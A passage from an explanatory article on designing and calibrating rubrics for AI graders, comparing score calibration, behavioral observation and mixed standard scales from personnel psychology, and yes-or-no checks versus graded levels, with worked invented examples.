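The last column divides each correlation by the square root of the human ratings' reliability, a standard correction that estimates what the correlation would be if the human averages contained no random error. After the correction, verbosity moves from fourth place to first, so its raw correlation mostly reflects noisy human ratings. Deference, which concerns staying within the request and withholding judgment, remains clearly the lowest. The estimates are rough because there are only 25 models. The 95% interval for deference runs from −0.21 to 0.59 before the correction.

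The AI graders' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. Contreras takes this as a sign that AI graders rely on length. But the difference between people and graders may be small, because the same correction raises the human correlation to 0.79, though people probably do count a long, useful answer as less wordy than a padded one.

The HelpSteer2 results in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison support the same conclusion. Weighted kappa between the graders and the labels was 0.58 to 0.69 for the amount of detail in a reply, which is easy to see, and at most 0.33 for the other three qualities. A single agreement figure for a whole rubric can therefore hide a criterion on which the grader is of little use.

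### Fitting the grader's scores to human scores

If a grader consistently scores work one level too low, a developer can leave the rubric unchanged and correct the scores afterward, which is called calibration. People score a sample of the work, and the developer finds a rule that converts the grader's scores into the human scores, then applies it to the grader's scores on new work.

In the invented example below, people and three AI graders score four replies for empathy. Grader H scores too low, Grader J's scores are too close together, and Grader K puts the replies in the wrong order. Adding 1 to H's scores converts them to the human scale, as does doubling J's scores and subtracting 3. For K, the least-squares line is 1.4 plus 0.6 times the score.

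| Reply | Human score | H | H corrected | J | J corrected | K | K corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.8 |

The correction removes all the error from H's and J's scores. K still wrongly rates the first reply above the second and the third above the fourth, because the correction doesn't change the order of its scores. K's average squared error falls from 1 to 0.8, but only because the line pulls every score toward the middle, so K now avoids the ends of the scale.

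RULERS, a 2026 framework for grading with a fixed rubric, includes a calibration step that adjusts the grader's scores to match the distribution of human scores without changing the language model. If people give a 5 to a tenth of the replies, the grader's top tenth become 5s. This also works for H and J. It would not correct K's scores, which are all wrong but already have the same distribution as the human ones (one each of 2, 3, 4 and 5).

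When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every score on the learner essays, Jev Choice's exact matches rose from 13.4% to 50.4%, and the five main graders ended up between 46.8% and 59.6%. Most of their apparent failure was therefore a constant offset. The correction did less for weighted kappa, which rose from 0.15 to only 0.34 for Jev Choice, below the human raters' 0.50. The graders also compressed the scale, which adding a constant doesn't change. Their scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels for each one-level rise in the human label.

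A correction may not carry over to other work, even under the same rubric. On the two sets of conversations with identical wording for "engaging", adding a level to Luna's scores raised its exact matches from 26.7% to 78.3% on one set and lowered them from 59.7% to 34.7% on the other. The developer therefore needs human scores from the kind of work the grader will score. A fairly small sample is enough to estimate a constant offset. If the gaps between grader and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 levels, 64 scored replies give the average gap to within about 0.2 levels.

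Adjusting scores after grading also can't separate drawings that received the same score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to most of the unrecognizable clocks and to many drawings that deserved a 1, so any rule that changes those 1s to 0s will also change the correct ones. A grader that reports a probability for each score can help, because two drawings with the same score may have very different probabilities of being a 0. LLM-Rubric, a 2024 method, fits these probabilities to each human rater's scores.

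Even a well-fitted grader may do little better than always guessing the most common level for each quality. On HelpSteer2, that guess matched the human labels 60.0% of the time, while the five main graders matched them 39.2% to 54.6% of the time. A developer should therefore check that the corrected scores beat the guess on replies not used in the fitting.

Calibration also assumes that the human scores are correct. A grader that had detected the false claim in the SD card answer would learn to score such answers higher if it were calibrated to the raters who called that answer entirely accurate.

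## Whether graded levels or yes-or-no checks work better

A rubric author who struggles to describe five levels of empathy can ask simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply to the grieving mother acknowledges the death and whether it asks how old the children are. A program can add up the answers, and the grader doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Several AI benchmarks now use checks like these. By the end of the 1970s, psychologists had two rating forms that also split one judgment into several smaller ones.

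### Estimating how often each act occurred

Pulakos had some of her students count how often a manager did each of 24 things in a short recording. They used a behavioral observation scale, a type of form that the psychologists Gary Latham and Kenneth Wexley developed in the 1970s. Nobody can keep an exact count over a year, so in staff appraisals raters usually estimate the frequency, from "almost never" to "almost always".

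Birkenbach (1984), in *Halo, Central Tendency, and Leniency in Performance Appraisal*, built a rating scale for charge hands, who supervise small crews in a factory. Interviews with 17 supervisors produced about 150 incidents, and merging similar ones left 51. Twelve supervisors then rated how critical and how frequent each behavior was. Birkenbach dropped any behavior that averaged below 3 out of 5 on either question, which left 40 items under seven criteria. For one item, the rater reports how often the charge hand makes sure machine settings match the specifications. Adding up the answers gives a score for each criterion and a total.

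Nobody has to place these items between poor and excellent, so the form doesn't need the middle anchors that BARS developers struggle to find. But adding up the answers creates weights that nobody chose. Technical work has ten items and attendance has two, so technical work counts five times as much in the total. A long list of checks for an AI grader has the same problem unless its author sets the weights.

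Nine supervisors rated 30 charge hands on a plain scale and, a week later, on the observation scale, which had the same seven criteria. The observation scale did not reduce rating errors overall. Its average correlation between criteria was about 0.66, compared with 0.51 on the plain scale. By the usual measure that means more halo, although the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the difference may be arithmetical, because a sum of several answers contains less random error than a single rating, which raises correlations even if halo stays the same.

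Murphy, Martin and Garcia doubted that people who fill in behavioral observation scales are reporting what they observed. For *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?* (1982), they ran two experiments in which a total of 91 students rated videotaped lectures. In the second, students used both an observation scale and a plain scale, either immediately or after a delay. The two sets of ratings were more closely related after the delay, probably because students who had forgotten the details inferred how often behaviors had occurred from their general impression.

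An AI grader with the whole reply in its prompt doesn't need to make such inferences. The experts who set the correct scores for Pulakos were in a similar position because they had studied scripts of the recordings. Their scores on the observation scale correlated with the expert scores on the BARS at 0.91 to 0.97, depending on the criterion. For raters who know the material that well, counting acts and judging quality seem to produce almost the same ranking.

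An observation scale rates how often a behavior occurs, but a grader who sees only one reply can mostly judge just whether it occurred, so the scale becomes a checklist. Babbitt and Nystrom suggest that yes-or-no checklists suit observable job behavior. Asking about the children's ages is observable in this sense, more so than a gentle tone.

### Better than, equal to or worse than

A mixed standard scale, introduced by the psychologists Blanz and Ghiselli in 1972, has three statements for each criterion, describing good, middling and poor performance. The form lists the statements for all the criteria in random order and doesn't label them by level. The rater marks whether the person is better than each statement (+), about the same (0) or worse (−). Blanz and Ghiselli hoped that raters who couldn't see the scale would find it harder to be lenient.

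Suppose the statements about a helpline volunteer's empathy are:

- Good: asks about the caller's children and suggests words that suit their ages.
- Middling: says he is sorry for the caller's loss, then gives general tips.
- Poor: remarks that everybody loses a parent sooner or later.

*The Development of Two Performance Appraisal Systems for Firefighters* (Holmgren, 1981) explains a scoring method devised by Saal. A +, 0 or − is worth 8, 7 or 6 points on the good statement, 5, 4 or 3 on the middling one, and 2, 1 or 0 on the poor one. Subtracting 8 from the sum gives a score from 1 to 7. A quicker way to get the same score is to start at 4, add one for each plus and subtract one for each minus.

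Only seven of the 27 possible patterns make logical sense.

| Good statement | Middling statement | Poor statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 7 |
| 0 | + | + | 6 |
| − | + | + | 5 |
| − | 0 | + | 4 |
| − | − | + | 3 |
| − | − | 0 | 2 |
| − | − | − | 1 |

A manager who thinks the volunteer falls short of the good statement but is better than the other two gives him 6 + 5 + 2 − 8 = 5. If another manager marks him + on the good statement, − on the middling one and + on the poor one, he also gets 8 + 3 + 2 − 8 = 5, even though this manager has rated him both above good performance and below middling performance.

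The second manager may have been careless, or she may be right on both counts because the volunteer chooses excellent words for children but never tells a caller he is sorry. In that case, the statements mix two qualities, sympathy and suitable advice, that don't always occur together. The employer couldn't see this from a BARS rating of 5, or from the mixed standard score without the three marks behind it.

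With enough ratings, an employer can look for the cause of inconsistent answers. If they come from one manager rating many volunteers, she probably needs training. If they come from many managers rating one volunteer, his work may be uneven. If many managers give inconsistent answers about everyone's empathy, the statements about empathy need rewriting.

This works only if inconsistent answers are fairly unusual. In *Effects of Standard Extremity on Mixed Standard Scale Performance Ratings*, Barnes-Farrell and Weiss (1983) had 248 students rate their psychology instructors on four criteria, using statements that had already passed retranslation and scaling. About 58% of the ratings came from inconsistent patterns, compared with the 74% that random marks would have produced. Only 21 students had no inconsistent patterns. Students who were inconsistent on one criterion were only slightly more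 likely to be inconsistent on another, and which instructor they rated made almost no difference. The inconsistency therefore seems to come mainly from the form, or from how people respond to a form that hides its scale, though unmotivated students may have added to it.

The scores also depended on how extreme the good and poor statements were. The average score for instructors' knowledge was 4.57 with the most extreme statements and 5.54 with the mildest, probably because a modest example of good teaching is easier to surpass. The scoring method treats every good statement alike, however extreme it is.

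Holmgren's results with firefighters were more favorable to the mixed standard scale. Compared with a BARS that used the same pool of statements, it was more reliable, distinguished better between firefighters and was more closely related to outside measures. Raters also preferred it. But the outside measures included seniority and education, which are poor substitutes for job performance, and Holmgren did not recommend either form for the whole department without revisions.

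A developer could apply the idea to an AI grader by asking it four separate questions: does the reply reach at least level 2, at least level 3, at least level 4, and level 5? The level is one plus the number of yes answers. If the grader answered yes for level 4 but no for level 3, that would reveal a conflict between those two descriptions, which a single score would not show.

### Which form helps people improve

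A form may be more useful to the person being rated even if it measures performance no better than another. Latham and Mann (2006), in *Advances in the Science of Performance Appraisal*, describe how psychologists shifted their attention from the statistics of ratings to how people react to them. They argue that a form should specify what an employee must start, stop or continue doing. An observation scale fits this description well, although Latham, as one of its inventors, is not a neutral judge.

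In *A Comparison of Three Methods of Performance Appraisal*, Tziner, Joanis and Murphy (2000) compared ratings of 96 police officers on plain scales, BARS or observation scales. Officers rated on the observation scale were the most satisfied with their appraisal and had the most favorable view of their goals for improvement. Experts also judged the goals from observation scales to be the most specific and observable.

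Plain scales did better than Tziner and colleagues had predicted. For officers' attitudes and the quality of their goals, plain scales were generally as good as observation scales and as good as or better than BARS. The observation scale's lead over plain scales therefore can't have been large or consistent, and the extra work of writing anchors brought no advantage here.

One possible reason is that an anchor may describe something the person never had a chance to do. A volunteer who gets a 3 beside an anchor about a bereaved mother learns little if no bereaved mother called him. A statement like "Rarely asks about the caller's family" tells him what to change. A 3 without an anchor at least lets the manager explain it in her own words. The study did not measure whether the officers' work improved or whether any of the scores were accurate.

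AI developers can use failed checks as feedback too. Rao and Callison-Burch had Llama 3.1 8B write peer reviews of ten papers, and an AI grader applied ten yes-or-no criteria. Another model used the failed criteria to rewrite Llama's instructions. One revision of a vague, one-line instruction raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.85, about the same as instructions written by an expert (0.82). With a different grader and fresh reviews, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, below the expert instructions' 0.78. The same criteria supplied both the feedback and the final score, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the instructions to the checks. Repeating the experiment with feedback from graded levels would show whether the yes-or-no format mattered.

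### Two categories or three

*ResearchRubrics*, released in November 2025, contains 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria written by people. Three AI systems answered the requests, and three AI graders marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The graders' verdicts were compared with those of nine human experts.

The researchers measured agreement between the grader and the humans with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. A category's F1 score combines the share of the grader's verdicts in that category that the humans agreed with and the share of the humans' verdicts that the grader matched. Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three categories, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. The researchers concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good answers from bad ones.

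Some of that gap comes from chance. A grader that guesses each category at its true rate gets an F1 equal to that rate. The rates add up to 1, so macro F1 for guessing is 1/2 with two categories and 1/3 with three. Averaged over all graders and systems, the reported macro F1 is 0.73 with two categories and 0.55 with three. These scores are 0.23 and 0.21 above guessing, so by this measure the gap almost disappears. But those margins are 46% and 32% of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement, so chance does not explain the whole gap.

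A more serious problem is that the researchers created the yes-or-no verdicts from the three-way ones by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The graders never answered a yes-or-no question, and merging the two categories automatically removes every disagreement between them. The invented verdicts below, on 100 criteria, show the effect.

| Human verdict | Grader: satisfied | Grader: partially satisfied | Grader: not satisfied |
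|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 36 | 10 | 4 |
| Partially satisfied | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Not satisfied | 5 | 8 | 17 |

The grader matches the humans 59 times with three categories and 73 times with two, because merging the lower categories removes 14 disagreements. Macro F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.73, much as in the real results, even though none of the grader's verdicts changed.

The comparison reverses under quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than near misses. For these verdicts, it is 0.54 with three categories and 0.46 with two. The partial category adds information here, even though the grader often gets it wrong. The published figures can't show whether the same is true of the real verdicts, so they don't establish that partial credit is useless.

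The scores of the three research systems support the researchers a little better, because partial credit did not separate the systems more clearly. Gemini's system came first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third under both schemes, and the gap between first and last was 0.111 with partial credit and 0.128 without it. Three systems are too few to show how partial credit would affect others, particularly systems that often give incomplete answers.

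Wording mattered as much as the number of categories. Adding short examples to the criteria raised two-way agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1 to 3 percentage points and three-way agreement by 3 to 4. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, two-way agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely above guessing, so even yes-or-no criteria can be confusing.

To find out whether two categories are easier for graders, researchers would have to give one group of graders and human raters a two-way question and another group a three-way question. Merging "partially" into "no" after the ratings are collected isn't equivalent, because it counts every incomplete answer as a no, while people who can't choose "partially" may rate some of those answers yes.

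### What each form leaves out

The Salamandra developers used yes-or-no rubrics for some criteria because even human experts could not tell five levels apart. This is a better reason, since if experts can't reliably distinguish a 3 from a 4, an AI grader has no dependable standard to match. It supports yes-or-no checks only for the criteria where experts have this trouble, and even there they may be able to tell three levels apart.

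Rao and Callison-Burch designed their software, Autorubric, to allow both forms in one rubric. A criterion can be a yes-or-no check, a set of ordered levels or a choice between unordered categories, and each answer has a value from 0 to 1. The author gives each criterion a weight, which can be negative for a fault. In a rubric with at least one positive weight, the score is:

score = sum of (weight × value) ÷ sum of positive weights

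The program then restricts the result to the range from 0 to 1. By default, it makes a separate call for each criterion, and the grader can answer that it cannot assess a criterion. That answer would have been appropriate for the timeliness of surgical feedback, which a grader had to judge from a transcript without timings.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on 100 chatbot conversations, the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, had the most exact matches, at 87%. But naturalness, which had graded levels, had a higher kappa (0.72 against 0.64). The two kappas were calculated differently, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore don't rank the formats. They advise using a yes-or-no check where there is a defensible threshold, and graded levels where differences of degree are meaningful.

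Yes-or-no checks don't remove differences in severity between graders either. In another of their tests, two models applied the same 931 yes-or-no criteria to reports from AI research systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's system an average score of 0.620, while Gemini-3-Flash gave it 0.771. The graders disagreed on about 14 to 15% of the criteria that asked for lists or depth, but on 28% of those about critical analysis.

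The grieving mother's chatbot shows what each form discards. The table applies three checks and a single empathy scale to four invented replies.

| Reply | Acknowledges the death | Asks the children's ages | Suggests wording | Checks passed | Empathy, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: kind and gently worded throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Second: "Sorry he died. Kids' ages? Just say, 'Grandpa's dead.'" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 |
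| Third: a warm condolence and gentle wording | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth: gentle wording and a question about ages | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 4 |

The checks can't distinguish the first reply from the second, because each check records only whether something is present, not how well the chatbot did it. They rank the curt second reply above the warm third one. They also don't measure whether the parts fit together, so a chatbot could learn that the children are three and five, suggest wording that only a teenager would understand, and still pass.

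The empathy scale ranks the first two replies sensibly, but it gives the third and fourth the same score for different failings. A developer who sees two 4s doesn't know whether to work on condolences or on questions. The checks identify the problem immediately, and they avoid the gaps that arise when a level joins several conditions with "and".

Adding more checks can recover some of what is missing. For example, "Is the wording gentle enough for a young child?" would catch the second reply. But "gentle enough" is as open to interpretation as "suitably" in a level descriptor, and the grader can only answer yes or no to a question of degree.

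### Checks with one graded item

A developer could keep the three checks and add one graded item for how well the tone and wording suit this mother, which the checks don't cover. The item should not cover empathy in general, because a reply with no question about the children's ages could then lose points twice, once on the check and again on the scale.

Suppose each check has a weight of 1 and the graded item has a weight of 2, with its five levels worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Autorubric's formula then gives these scores.

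| Reply | Checks passed | Tone and fit, 1 to 5 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Fourth | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |

The third reply now scores above the second, as it should. The second and fourth have the same total, so the developer still needs the separate answers to know what went wrong. Choosing the weights also takes judgment. If the graded item had a weight of 0.5, the second reply would score 0.86 and the third 0.71, and the curt reply would again be ahead.

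Each yes-or-no question should go to the grader in a separate call, because Huynh and colleagues found that a grader given a whole list at once answered yes to nearly everything. Scores on the graded item should also be compared separately with human scores, because some graders avoid the top levels.

There is little evidence for this combined design. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a rubric with mixed formats, but they did not compare it with checks alone or levels alone on the same qualities. A language model also wrote both the conversations and the reference labels. A proper comparison would apply all three designs to the same replies and measure agreement with people who had ranked those replies without seeing the rubrics. Each design would also need the same number of calls. The combined design uses four per reply, so it should be compared with the average of four scores on the empathy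 scale, not a single score.

The replies should include many pairs like the second and third, where checks and levels rank the two replies differently. If the combined rubric orders those pairs no better than the empathy scale alone, the checks may still be worth keeping as feedback but should not affect the score.
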